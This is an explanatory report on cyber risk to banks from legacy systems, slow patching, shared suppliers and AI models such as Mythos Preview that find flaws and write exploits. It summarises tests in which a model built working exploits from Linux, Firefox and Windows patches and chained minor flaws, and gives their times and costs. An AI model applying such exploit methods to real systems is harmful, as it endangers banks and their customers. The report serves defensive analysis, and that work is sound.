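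An old component can delay the repair of a flaw in modern software, even when a patch comes promptly. Suppose someone finds a serious flaw in the encryption library that the connecting software uses, and the library's maintainers issue a patch within a day. The new version drops an outdated encryption method, which happens to be the only one the inherited ledger can use. If the bank installs the patch, payments from every account on that ledger will stop. To keep those payments running, the bank can update the ledger's communications program, if anybody still maintains it, or add a machine to translate between the two systems, which it then has to maintain as well. It can also put off the patch and leave the flaw open for a while.

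### Why repairs take so long

Suppliers eventually stop issuing patches for their products, and systems that no longer receive them are called end-of-life systems. The best official figures on these come from the European Central Bank (ECB), which sends an annual questionnaire to the large banks it supervises directly. The ECB's *IT and cyber risk* reports that 88% of these banks depended on at least one end-of-life system for critical activities in 2022, up five percentage points from the year before. A large bank has hundreds of systems or more, so the 88% includes banks with very few end-of-life systems. The average share of end-of-life systems among those supporting critical activities was 12%, down from 17%.

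The problem was therefore widespread but apparently shrinking. The figures are mostly the banks' own assessments and predate Mythos Preview by more than three years. In another review, the ECB had called the banks' assessments of their own IT governance overly optimistic and named the use of end-of-life systems in critical processes as a particular difficulty.

A bank's forgotten office server may be harder to patch than the system that runs its ledger, because vendors sometimes stop supporting newer systems before older ones. Microsoft ended ordinary support for Windows 10 in October 2025, ten years after releasing it, whereas IBM still maintains a line of mainframes that goes back to the 1960s.

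Even where a supplier still issues patches, the bank needs people who know its own code. Siegel told Backbase that few people today know COBOL, and IBM notes that the engineers who designed the original system have often left. Some banks also lack a full list of what they run, so they can miss programs that need patches. In the ECB's survey, 45% reported at least one gap in IT asset management, the record of which systems a bank has and where they are.

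Security fixes to old bank programs also take longer because staff have to check far more by hand. Programmers today usually write automated tests along with their code and run them after each change to see whether anything has broken, but programs from the 1970s and 1980s often have few or none. Over the decades, other programs may have come to depend on an old program's quirks, such as the order in which it posts payments overnight. A fix that changes one of these quirks could produce wrong balances the next morning.

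Customers and regulators also have little patience with downtime. Early in 2025, the British parliament's Treasury Committee asked nine banks and building societies about IT failures that had kept customers from using their services. The nine reported at least 158 incidents and a combined 803 hours of outages (the headline's 33 days) between January 2023 and February 2025, according to Cyprus Mail's *Britain's top banks clocked up 33 days worth of IT glitches* (2025). That averages between three and four hours a month for each bank, and about five hours per incident. A bank that faces questions from parliament over outages on this scale cannot easily switch off its ledger for repairs.

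The total did not include the outage that had prompted the inquiry. On the morning of 31 January 2025, a payday for many people and the deadline for British tax returns, Barclays' mainframe began to slow down. Barclays told the committee that the cause was a software problem in the mainframe's operating system, and that the mainframe underpins its core banking applications. During the three-day incident, 56% of online payments failed, according to Computer Weekly's *Big bank systems down for over 800 hours in last two years*, and the bank expected to pay customers between £5 million and £7.5 million. The outage was not caused by an attack, but it shows how much depends on the mainframe, since customers with a working app could not pay their bills.

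None of this proves that old systems fail more often than new ones. ICAEW's *Resilience of banking* reports that the two most common causes the nine banks gave were problems at outside suppliers and planned changes to systems. Newer channels also go wrong. In March 2026, some Lloyds customers could see other people's transactions on the bank's digital channels, according to Reuters' *UK lawmakers question Lloyds over account glitch that exposed customers' details* (2026).

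Planned changes matter most for the argument about Mythos because a patch is a planned change. The IMF's *Cyber Risk and Financial Stability* (2025), a study of the euro area, found that technology failures were still the leading source of outages in banking and financial market infrastructures, mainly because of weak controls over installing new systems and changing existing ones. Banks therefore have a good reason for some of their slowness to patch. If a bank makes changes twice as fast without improving its controls, the outages it causes may outnumber the break-ins it prevents.

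Finally, many legacy systems are hard to secure because their designers did not have security in mind, as the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) pointed out in *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026). When only clerks at terminals inside the bank could reach a ledger program, its programmers had little reason to make it check whether a correctly formatted request was legitimate. Decades later, the same program may receive requests from millions of phones through several other machines. Adding the missing checks now is harder than patching a mistake in the code.

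### Why banks don't simply replace them

In early 2018, the British bank TSB still rented its computer systems from its former owner, Lloyds. Over a weekend that April, it moved the records of about five million customers to a new platform built by the technology company of its current owner, the Spanish bank Sabadell. The data arrived intact, but the platform started failing at once. Many customers could not get into their accounts, and all of the bank's branches had problems.

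TSB did not return to normal until December of that year. It paid £32.7 million in compensation, and in December 2022 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority and Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £48.65 million. The regulators found that it had not organised and controlled the migration adequately or managed the risks from its main supplier.

Lloyds' computers worked, and TSB left them mostly to save money and gain independence. The failure is therefore evidence that moving to a new system is dangerous, whatever the age of the old one. TSB also moved nearly all its customers at once. Moving them in stages is safer, but the bank then has to run and patch two ledgers for years.

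The ECB's advice reflects this difficulty. In July 2026 Claudia Buch, who chairs its supervisory board, told the heads of the large euro-area banks to speed up patching and protect internet-facing systems in the short term, and listed replacing legacy technology among the longer-term measures (Buch, 2026, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*). Where replacement isn't feasible, the ECB advises banks to add controls around the old system, such as dividing the network so that an intruder in one part can't easily reach another.

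### Is the mainframe really the weak point?

Costin Raiu, a security researcher and co-founder of TLPBLACK, told Reuters in April that a model like Mythos "would have a field day" with certain IBM systems, which he called one example of the ancient technologies behind finance. He pointed to earlier research on vulnerabilities in IBM products, which is a reason to expect flaws but not evidence that Mythos had found any.

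There is a good case that the old core is the safest part of a bank. Only a few internal machines can send it requests, most attackers don't know its operating system, and the bank watches it closely. Break-ins to mainframes and older core systems are rare, according to American Banker's *Knock on wood*. Ryan Hildebrand of Bankwell, a small American bank, told the magazine that the exposure is at the companies that supply core processing, digital banking and loan applications. Buch put internet-facing systems first in her order of work, which fits this view. But the rarity of mainframe break-ins is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because criminals who can get in by tricking an employee don't need to learn how a mainframe works.

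Alenka Grealish, an analyst at the research firm Celent, replied in the same article that models like Mythos can read COBOL and quickly work out how to compromise it. If obscurity was a large part of the protection, that ability makes the systems less secure. But an attacker would first need the code, and banks don't sell their own ledger programs. COBOL programs also mostly use fixed-size fields, so they are probably less prone to the memory errors that made up most of Anthropic's published examples, and their flaws would more often be logic errors.

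Attackers need the source code less than they used to when they look for flaws in products on general sale. Mythos Preview can work from a compiled copy, and the ESRB wrote that even current models can consistently reverse-engineer patches in a very short time. An attacker can find the flaw by comparing the program before and after the patch. End-of-life systems are especially exposed because the supplier patches only the versions it still supports. Older versions often contain the same faulty code, so the patch can reveal a flaw that their users will never get a fix for.

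A better reply to the objection is that an attacker may not need a flaw in the mainframe. If the ledger accepts instructions from its connecting software without further checks, it will carry out any correctly formatted payment instruction sent by someone who has taken control of that software. SouthState Correspondent told smaller American banks in *How to explain the Claude Mythos risk to your bank board* that many of the flaws Mythos uncovers are in the connections between systems or at partners, including core system providers.

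Accepting this reply means dropping part of the original claim. If attackers get in through the connecting layer, the flaw that matters most is probably in fairly modern software, as the objection says. The old ledger makes the damage worse because it does little checking of its own, and it slows the repair. The mainframes may also be full of undiscovered holes, but the argument does not depend on that.

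### What banks found when they used the model

By May, several of the largest American banks were running Mythos Preview on their own systems. JPMorgan Chase had access from the start, and Goldman Sachs, Citigroup, Bank of America, Morgan Stanley and BNY followed. Euro-area banks still had no access in July, according to Cyprus Mail, so nearly all public information about the results concerns American banks.

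Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes* (2026) gives the most detailed account, drawing on unnamed people at the banks and others who knew of the findings. One source said the model was turning up several hundred to thousands of vulnerabilities, ranked low to moderate. Banks would normally leave many such flaws for later. But several sources said the model was expert at chaining lower-risk flaws into a high-risk one, which makes it harder to judge from individual rankings which flaws can wait.

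In some cases, banks were patching flaws in days when it might earlier have taken weeks, and two of Reuters' sources said the extra work could lead banks to take systems offline more often. A source at a major bank said the findings were also adding to the pressure to upgrade ageing technology near the end of its support. This single anonymous remark is the closest thing to direct evidence that old systems were especially exposed. The sources did not say how many of the flaws were in ledgers, connecting software or ordinary office programs.

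Bank executives sounded calmer in public. Ted Pick, the chief executive of Morgan Stanley, spoke of "continuous improvement" and said this was not a new phenomenon. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan said banks were rather well protected, but that not everything they relied on was. But Alexandra Mousavizadeh, who runs the research firm Evident, told American Banker that big banks had said in private conversations that they would need a year to create the necessary updates. If that is accurate, slow repair is a problem even for the richest banks.

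In October, Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, said the bank had taken on 1,000 contractors in the second quarter to help with patching, in addition to 3,000 people already in that area, according to International Business Times' *Bank of America Hired 1,000 Contractors to Patch Software Flaws*. The contractors were still there, and the work covered both internal software and suppliers' code. Some reports put the cost at over $200 million for the third quarter, but that sum includes work on money-laundering controls, and nobody outside the bank can separate the two.

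Bank of America did not disclose how many flaws it had found or patched (Global Security Mag, *Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to patch software vulnerabilities*), and Moynihan did not say how serious they were (Cybernews, *Bank of America hires 1,000 contractors to fix flaws found by Mythos*). The hiring is good evidence that repairing flaws at a large bank takes a lot of human work. It is weaker evidence about old systems, because a bank with only modern software would also need more staff if the number of patches suddenly rose.

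Moynihan expects the cost to fall, saying "Once you patch, you don't have to patch as much". But John Strand, who owns the security firm Black Hills Information Security, told Global Security Mag that the work will not end, because software keeps changing and new flaws keep appearing. Moynihan may be closer to the truth about the oldest code, since a program that hardly changes gains few new flaws and each repair lasts, but the connecting software and the apps change all the time. Suppliers are preparing for regular work. In November, FIS, which sells core banking software, was introducing monthly security patches and more than doubling its security spending, according to Wong (2026) in *FIS rolls out monthly security patches as Mythos exposes hidden flaws*.

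## How automated exploitation shortens the time to repair a flaw

Slow repairs harm a bank only if attackers exploit a flaw before the bank fixes it. Often they could not, because skilled people needed days or weeks to turn a known flaw into a working attack. The third premise is that AI has removed most of that delay, so exploits now arrive faster than patches. The evidence that a model can write exploits quickly is strong, but the evidence that this has sped up real attackers is more mixed.

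### From discovery to installation

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a database program that many banks use. She reports it privately to the program's maker and, by custom, keeps it secret for up to 90 days. As Anthropic explained in May, if a patch comes out sooner, she waits about another 45 days before publishing the details so that users have time to update. The maker reproduces the flaw, writes a fix and releases it. A bank then has to find its affected machines, test the patch, and install it on a night when the machines can restart.

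Defenders used to have more time to repair a flaw before attackers could exploit it. Few people had the skill to find one, so a flaw usually stayed secret. When one did become public, the announcement often included only a demonstration or a theoretical attack, according to the ESRB. Attackers still had to write an exploit and adapt it to a particular bank, which could test its patch in the meantime.

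Anthropic no longer expects a flaw to stay secret for 90 days, because when one model finds a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too. It is therefore shortening its disclosure deadlines for reports sent from 1 January 2027, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026).

| Step | Old limit | New limit |
|---|---|---|
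| Publishing a high or critical flaw | 90 days | 30 days |
| Publishing any other flaw | 90 days | 45 days |
| Calling in an outside coordinator if the maintainer does not reply | 30 days | 15 days |
| Releasing full technical details after a patch | 45 days | 30 days |

A shorter disclosure deadline pushes software makers to fix flaws faster. But if a maker misses it, customers learn of the flaw when attackers do and have no patch to install. Anthropic will agree on separate timetables for critical infrastructure and for software that is hard to update, which may include some of the software banks run.

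### What attackers learn from a patch

Comparing a program before and after a patch shows an attacker roughly where the flaw was, because a patch usually changes only a small part of the code. The attacker still has to work out what input triggers the flaw, and then how to get from a crash to control of the machine. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, an Anthropic study (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), describes this as slow work for specialists until recently. It cites a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant, in which 16 of 25 N-days took a month or more to exploit. The study's most famous example, the WannaCry ransomware, struck 59 days after Microsoft's patch in 2017, but it fits less well because its makers used a leaked exploit and didn't have to work one out from the patch.

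Anthropic's April report included its first test of N-days. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known memory flaws in the Linux kernel, all reported in 2024 and 2025, and asked it to pick out those that looked exploitable. It selected 40. For each, it then tried to write an exploit that would give an ordinary user full control of the machine, using other flaws if necessary. More than half of these attempts succeeded without human help. One of them started from a flaw that let a user change only single bits of memory.

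The patches had been public for over a year, so the model's training data could have included discussions of these flaws. Carlini and colleagues doubted that this explained the result, because the model had written equally sophisticated exploits for new flaws. To use these exploits, an attacker would also need to have an account on the machine already, and the two that the report describes in detail require a permission that is disabled on most well-secured machines.

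The June study by Xiao and colleagues was a better test. They took 18 security fixes to the part of Firefox that runs web pages' code, and gave each model the changed lines along with copies of the program from before and after the fix. Mythos Preview produced a crash from 14 of the fixes, the first in about 12 minutes. It turned eight of them into working exploits, the first in just under an hour and all eight in roughly 12 hours. The next best model, Opus 4.8, produced two exploits. Firefox's code is public, so anyone could read these fixes before the releases containing them reached users, a median of 19 days later.

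Windows was harder because Microsoft keeps its source code secret. The researchers used 21 patches from January and February 2026, too recent for any of the models to have seen in training. Mythos Preview used 18 of the patched flaws to crash the system and eight to gain full control. Those eight exploits cost a total of $15,700, or about $2,000 each. Microsoft's update service for businesses typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of a company's machines, and forces a restart only on day 11.

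These tests leave out much of a real attack. The Firefox test ran without the browser's other protections, and the Windows flaws help only an attacker who already has some access to the system. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that attackers must also find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection, but still conclude that one person could turn a month's patches into exploits in an afternoon. That goes beyond their results, because the model failed to exploit 13 of the 21 Windows flaws, though an attacker doesn't need to exploit all of them.

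The ESRB's *Systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026), the formal warning that its board adopted on 25 June, states that AI models can now write exploits in minutes or hours, when the same work took human experts days or weeks. Anthropic's results support the claim of hours for a full exploit, but support minutes only for a crash. In its longer report, the ESRB also wrote that the time between the first attack using a flaw and widespread automated attacks was shrinking from weeks to hours. Anthropic's tests did not measure that, and the ESRB based the claim on what models can "reportedly" do.

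Faster exploitation can expose even a well-run bank. Suppose, using invented numbers, that attackers need 14 days after a patch comes out to write an exploit, and the bank installs the patch in 10. The bank is safe, with four days to spare. If the exploit takes 1 day instead, the same bank is exposed for 9 days. Cutting its patching time to 5 days would still leave it exposed for 4. The ESRB calls such periods unpatchable windows because ordinary diligence cannot close them.

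An exposed machine may not be broken into, because the attacker still has to reach it. The calculation also covers only exploits developed from the patch. The bank never had a buffer against an attacker who found the flaw before the patch existed.

### How soon real attacks begin

The newest independent figure, from the security company Rapid7, is that 71% of exploitation in the third quarter of 2026 began within a week of a flaw's disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*).

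CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026) reports similar results from a network of servers that share reports of attacks. Of 332 exploited flaws, attackers went after 36% within a day of publication and another 27% by the end of the first week. The data start in late 2024, about a year and a half before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so much of this speed predates the model.

*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports a much longer delay, based on a list of exploited flaws kept by the security company VulnCheck. The median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. The list includes old flaws that attackers have only recently begun to exploit, which lengthens the median. Some of the report's other figures count against a sudden change. About 200 flaws came under attack within 31 days of publication, in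 line with 2024 and 2025, and the share that attackers were already using by publication day fell from about 29% to 23%.

Those figures end in June. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) includes data to August and shows a larger increase. The group recorded 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). The researchers attributed most of the growth to N-days and raised the possibility that attackers were using language models to build exploits from patches and announcements.

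Zero-day attacks also rose, from an average of 8 a month to 11. At that rate, about 88 of the 141 flaws were zero-days, and faster patching would not have stopped the first attacks on any of them. The shrinking time available to repair a flaw is a real problem, but it affects a smaller share of the known attacks than the official warnings suggest.

One case in the Google data shows how a discovery by defenders can lead to attacks within days. An AI agent built for security research found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of the public announcement, and five more were doing so within seven. The attackers stole data and installed cryptocurrency-mining programs on the victims' machines.

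### When patches arrive faster than a bank can test them

The large number of serious patches makes it harder for a bank to cope with fast exploits. Microsoft's monthly update for July 2026 covered 622 vulnerabilities, 62 of them critical, according to Ullrich's *Microsoft Patch Tuesday July 2026* (2026). Another 427 were in Chromium, the code underlying Microsoft's browser. Across all suppliers, Rapid7 counted 8,539 disclosures of high or critical flaws in the second quarter, twice as many as a year earlier, according to Help Net Security's *8,539 reasons to rethink how vulnerabilities get patched* (2026).

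Organisations were falling behind on repairs even before this surge. The telecoms company Verizon studied more than 13,000 organisations for its annual security report. CyberScoop reported that their median time to patch a flaw fully had risen from 32 days to 43. In 2025 they fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of those known to be under attack, down from 38% the year before. Banks may do better, since the sample is not limited to them.

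Suppose a bank can test 40 critical patches a month but receives 100. After six months it has 360 untested patches, which would take nine months to test even if no more arrived. Suppliers often bundle many fixes into one update, so a bank can test them together. But if one fix breaks something, the bank may have to hold back the whole update.

The bank can keep testing at its usual pace and leave the flaws open, or cut the testing and risk breaking its own systems, a dilemma the ESRB described in its June warning. Banks have good reason to fear cutting tests. Planned changes already cause many of their outages, and a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted businesses around the world in July 2024. Regulators also require banks to test and approve changes in a structured way. The ESRB acknowledged that these rules keep systems stable but may slow the response to an attack.

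Banks usually deal with a backlog by ranking flaws and patching the most dangerous first. Garrity notes that a recent directive from the US cybersecurity agency CISA takes the same approach. It recommends patching within as little as three days in some cases, for example when there is evidence of attacks or the machine is open to the internet, and allows more time in others.

Ranking flaws takes time because someone at the bank has to assess each one separately. Ranking is also less reliable against a model that can chain minor flaws together. Suppliers' advice may be misleading too. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws in Anthropic's test as unlikely or less likely to be exploited, but Mythos Preview produced a crash from 13 of those 14. It gained full control through one that Microsoft had put in its lowest category.

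### Defences that hold while a patch waits

The best argument for ranking flaws is that attackers use so few of them. Google's researchers saw attacks on only 0.23% of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026. In VulnCheck's data, newly exploited flaws amounted to 1.4% of newly published ones. A bank with 360 untested patches therefore probably faces attacks on a handful of the flaws they fix, if any. These shares will rise somewhat, because evidence of an attack often surfaces months or years after publication. They also come from a time when exploits were expensive to write. At $2,000 per exploit, attackers could afford to try flaws they used to ignore.

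A bank can also protect a machine before patching it. Of the newly exploited flaws that Rapid7 tracked in the second quarter, 62% could be attacked over a network without a password or any action by the victim. Taking such a machine off the internet, or requiring a login before anyone can reach it, blocks many of these attacks. Another stopgap is a virtual patch, a filter that recognises an exploit's traffic and blocks it before it reaches the flawed program. CrowdSec distributes such filters to hundreds of thousands of servers. A filter can fail if the attacker finds a different way to trigger the flaw, so the bank still needs the real patch.

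Carlini and colleagues expect operating system defences to remain useful if they form a hard barrier, such as a rule that no area of memory can be both written to and run as code. Defences that only make an attack tedious may become much weaker, because a model can get through tedious steps quickly.

Removing unnecessary code from an attacker's reach protects against flaws that nobody has found yet. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* describes how Anthropic used its models to look for such code in 25 open-source projects. In OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to servers remotely, anyone could reach 4,500 lines of code for an experimental feature before the program checked whether the server allowed it. The feature was off by default, so most servers were exposed for no benefit. OpenSSH's developers responded with version 10.6, which puts about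 20% of the code out of reach of people who have not logged in.

AI speeds up repair too. Anthropic includes a suggested patch with its reports where it can, and Mozilla has moved Firefox's small updates from monthly to roughly weekly. The ESRB expects similar models to help banks find their own flaws and spot attacks by connecting scattered data. But writing the patch was seldom what delayed repairs at banks. When a supplier releases fixes weekly instead of monthly, a bank waits less for each fix but has to test and install updates more often.

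### What had been fixed by November 2026

Anthropic has reported flaws much faster than maintainers have patched them. As of May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high or critical flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, according to Techzine. Patching such a flaw took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked the company to slow down. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws of all severities to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, or 12%. The figure in May was 14% for high or critical flaws alone, but some of the reports counted in November were only days old. Even when a maintainer has released a patch, users may not have installed it.

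VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's itemised public ledger, compared with 629 in the summary on Anthropic's dashboard. The ledger's count had risen by only 15 since September, while the total number of findings had grown by almost 12,000. The ledger is probably incomplete, since VulnCheck itself traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic. VulnCheck found evidence of attacks on two of those 442.

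The main bottleneck is human checking, which Anthropic calls the rate-limiting step. A model can find a suspected flaw in minutes, but a person then has to reproduce it, decide whether it is real and how serious it is, and write a report that the maintainer can use. Anthropic's six outside firms had reviewed about a sixth of the nearly 38,000 suspected flaws. Nobody had yet had time to report some of the flaws that people had already confirmed.

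Anthropic now sends many findings to maintainers without the outside check, as some maintainers had asked. These made up 3,225 of the 5,087 reports. Maintainers get the information sooner but have to sort the findings themselves. Curl's developers have published 34 reports from Anthropic's free scanning service. According to VulnCheck, they decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, accepted six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. For curl at least, dropping the check would have wasted a lot of volunteers' time.

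Companies in Project Glasswing reported finding many more, with at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Anthropic thinks the true total is several times higher, because only some partners answered its survey. The partners can presumably fix flaws in their own products faster than volunteers can fix open-source code, but outsiders can't check this because CNA's report has no figure for repairs.

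In June, Schneier found it strange that Anthropic had reported so many flaws and that almost none had patches. The bottleneck explains much of this, but banks are still at risk because anyone else who finds a flaw can exploit it while it sits in a queue for months. Garrity had warned that other people would find the flaws first if they sat for too long. The ledger listed two duplicates in September and 1,670 in November, but some may be repeated findings by Anthropic's own models, so the duplicates are only weak evidence of how often outsiders find the same flaws.

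### How long attackers might keep the advantage

Anthropic, Google and the ESRB all expect defenders to have the advantage eventually. Carlini and colleagues compare models with fuzzers, which test programs with random data. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but they are now a standard part of defence. In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, deSouza (2026) wrote for Google Cloud that there will first be a "critical window of risk", but that code will be harder to exploit than ever once developers use AI to check it as they write it.

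Sources disagree about whether attackers or defenders have the advantage now, and for how long. Carlini and colleagues wrote only that attackers could have the advantage in the short term if AI companies were careless about releasing models. The ESRB expects attackers to lead in the short to medium term, because banks must keep services running, test changes and wait for suppliers. It expects the gains for defenders to arrive gradually "over the next few years". But Garrity argued in July that giving defenders access to advanced models was, for now, more likely to strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first, and that the available evidence did not support the alarm.

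Garrity and the ESRB disagree partly because they are considering different defenders. Garrity writes about software makers, who succeed if they find and patch a flaw before an attacker discovers it. The ESRB is concerned with banks, for which the release of a patch starts a new race to install it before attackers exploit the flaw. Both could be right about the same flaw. If software makers fix record numbers of flaws in a year, that year could be unusually dangerous for a bank that takes 43 days to install each fix.

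How long this lasts depends partly on how many serious flaws remain in the software banks use. If the number is limited, patches will become less frequent and banks can clear their backlogs. The ESRB presumes the number is large but gives no estimate, so its "few years" is a judgement about how quickly institutions adapt, not a forecast based on data.

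## How shared software and suppliers can make many banks fail together

The fourth premise is that banks share so much technology that one flaw can expose many of them to attack at the same time.

In April, officials often called the financial system "interconnected", which can mean two things. Banks owe each other money and send each other payments, so one bank's losses can become another's. Banks also run the same programs and buy services from the same companies, so two banks that have never done business together can fail at the same time. The fourth premise concerns only this shared technology. *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026), written for the IMF in June, said the main worry for financial stability was the scale AI gives to attacks on common technologies, more than new types of attack.

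### What banks share

Each bank runs its own copies of some shared software, such as Windows, web browsers and encryption libraries like OpenSSL. A flaw in one copy is in all of them, but an attacker still has to reach each bank separately, and each bank has to install the patch itself. The ESRB expects such flaws to produce clusters of successful attacks, because financial firms often use the same or very similar technology. In April 2021, for example, it emerged that hackers with suspected Chinese state backing had used a zero-day in Pulse Connect Secure, a remote-login product, to break into government agencies, defence companies and financial institutions in the United States and Europe.

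Banks that use the same cloud service depend on systems that the supplier runs. If those systems fail, all the banks can lose the service at once, and none of them can repair it. In autumn 2026 a network fault at Microsoft blocked Outlook email and Teams messaging around the world, according to Playtech.ro's *Băncile pot fi date peste cap și fără hackeri*. Banks can manage for a while without email, but they have also moved more important work to the cloud. The ECB (2025) warned in a November speech that banks had outsourced some critical functions to a handful of cloud companies that would be difficult or impossible to replace.

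Specialist suppliers are less well known outside finance. The recent incidents listed in the Bank of England's *Operational resilience in a macroprudential framework* include two involving such companies. In February 2023, a cyber attack hit ION, which provides services for clearing derivatives. In July 2024, an outage at Swift, which carries payment messages between banks, affected large-value payments in Britain and several other countries.

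Some suppliers can also change the software on their customers' machines, so an attacker who breaks into a supplier can reach its customers too. In July 2021 a criminal group exploited a flaw in a Kaseya program that IT firms use to manage their clients' computers remotely. The group hit about 60 of these IT firms and, through them, caused downtime at more than 1,000 companies.

The evidence about Mythos Preview is strong for operating systems, browsers and open-source libraries but thin for cloud systems, and no published test covers the specialist suppliers' own programs. It is therefore best for software that attackers would have to exploit one bank at a time, and weaker for the suppliers whose failure would stop many banks at once. This gap is smaller than it looks, because those suppliers also build on open-source code. The IMF says in *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence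 Fuels Cyberattacks* (2026) that closed, industry-specific financial software is harder to target than open-source code, but it expects this protection to erode quickly.

### Why a bank may not know its own exposures

Suppose a bank buys a program that reads scanned cheques. The program uses a free software library to handle images, and that library uses another one to unpack compressed files. If someone finds a flaw in the unpacking code, the bank is exposed, but its purchasing records show only the company that sold it the cheque reader. That company may not have a full list of the libraries in its own program. Regulators call this *nth-party risk*, meaning risk from a supplier's suppliers, however far down the chain.

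A bank can also know a supplier well and still misjudge its importance. Bank risk teams had not generally rated the security company CrowdStrike as a critical vendor before its faulty update in July 2024. The security chief of a large global bank said in *CrowdStrike outage spurs rethink on ‘critical’ vendors* that banks treat such companies as utilities and never think of them failing.

The European Union has tried to make these dependencies visible. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), in force since January 2025, requires most financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. The authorities use the registers to decide which suppliers are critical to the whole sector. A bank can't work this out alone because its own records don't show how many other banks use the same supplier.

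The registers have gaps, though. The ESRB notes that some firms are exempt and that the registers might miss dependencies further down the chain, including open-source components. A list of contracts can't easily capture those components, because a bank that downloads a free library usually signs no contract. This gap also complicates the argument about Mythos, because the model's record of finding flaws is best documented for open-source code.

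### Twenty banks and one component

Shared technology matters even if it doesn't make any one bank more likely to be breached. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose twenty banks each have a 2% chance of a serious breach in any year. The expected number of breaches is 20 × 0.02, or 0.4 a year.

If the breaches are independent, the chance that exactly *k* banks are breached in a year is C(20, *k*) × 0.02^*k* × 0.98^(20 − *k*), where C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* banks out of twenty. Adding this up for every *k* from 10 to 20 gives a chance of about 1.6 in a trillion that at least half the banks are breached in the same year.

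Now suppose that all twenty banks depend on one component, that attackers have a 2% chance of exploiting it in any year, and that this is the only way in. Each bank's risk is still 2%, so a risk manager at any one bank would see no difference between the two cases. The expected number of breaches is also still 0.4. But a successful attack now breaches all twenty banks, so the chance of losing at least ten in a year is 2%.

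The example leaves out a lot. Banks don't all buy the same product, and those that do configure it differently, so an exploit that works at one may fail at another. Banks also have other defences, such as filters and divided networks, that may stop an attacker who has a working exploit. The table adds some of these complications.

| Arrangement | Expected breaches a year | Chance of ten or more | Chance of all twenty |
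|---|---|---|---|
| Independent breaches | 0.4 | 1.6 in a trillion | practically zero |
| One shared component | 0.4 | 2% | 2% |
| Two components, each used by ten banks | 0.4 | about 4% | 0.04% |
| One shared component, each bank has a 50% chance of stopping the attack | 0.2 | about 1.2% | about 1 in 52 million |
| One shared component, each bank has a 75% chance of stopping the attack | 0.1 | about 0.03% | practically zero |

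Banks' own defences reduce the risk of many banks failing together by more than they reduce each bank's own risk. When each bank has a 75% chance of stopping the attack, its own risk falls by a factor of four, but the chance of losing ten or more banks falls by a factor of about 70. The calculation assumes that the banks' defences fail independently. If they all rely on the same security company's filter, an attacker who gets past it once can get past it everywhere, and most of that benefit disappears.

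Using two suppliers makes the loss of all twenty banks very unlikely, but it doubles the chance of losing ten, because there are now two components that can fail. Whether that is an improvement depends on how well the economy could manage with half of its banks.

Even a little sharing makes losing many banks together far more likely. If a shared component accounts for only a twentieth of each bank's risk, so that attackers have a 0.1% chance of exploiting it in a given year, the chance of losing at least ten banks is also about 0.1%. That is more than 600 million times the chance if breaches were independent. Real banks share some components, so the independent case is unrealistic. Nobody has good numbers for how likely attackers are to exploit a widely shared component, or for how many banks would stop them.

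### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

On Friday 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a defective update for its Falcon software, which companies use to detect intruders. A test that should have caught the error missed it. About 8.5 million Windows computers crashed, and many could not restart properly. The outage was an accident, not an attack, but it is the best recent example of what happens when one widely shared component fails everywhere on the same day.

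*CrowdStrike Outage Is Another Warning for Banks* (Davies, 2024) reports that banks, money managers and stock exchanges had hours of outages, with problems at Bank of America and JPMorgan Chase among others. The outage affected both large and small institutions. Those named in American Banker's *Beyond CrowdStrike* range from Fifth Third, with $214 billion in assets, to Canandaigua National Bank in New York State, with $5 billion, and include a supplier, ICE Mortgage Technology. In Asia, the outage affected at least five major banks in the Philippines, ten banks and finance companies in India, and the system that the Singapore Exchange uses to process trades after they are made, according to TABInsights' *Recent outages highlight urgent need for technology risk and resilience management*.

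Even so, the damage was uneven. Visa's payment processing worked normally, Citizens Bank reported very limited effects, and the brokers Raymond James and Interactive Brokers reported none, according to Kiplinger's *How the Tech Outage Impacted Banks and Finances*. KeyBank did not use CrowdStrike itself but was watching for trouble at its suppliers. Finextra's *Global IT outage a wake up call for financial markets* reports that European exchanges' order books stayed open, but trading was limited because the software that brokers use to place trades had problems.

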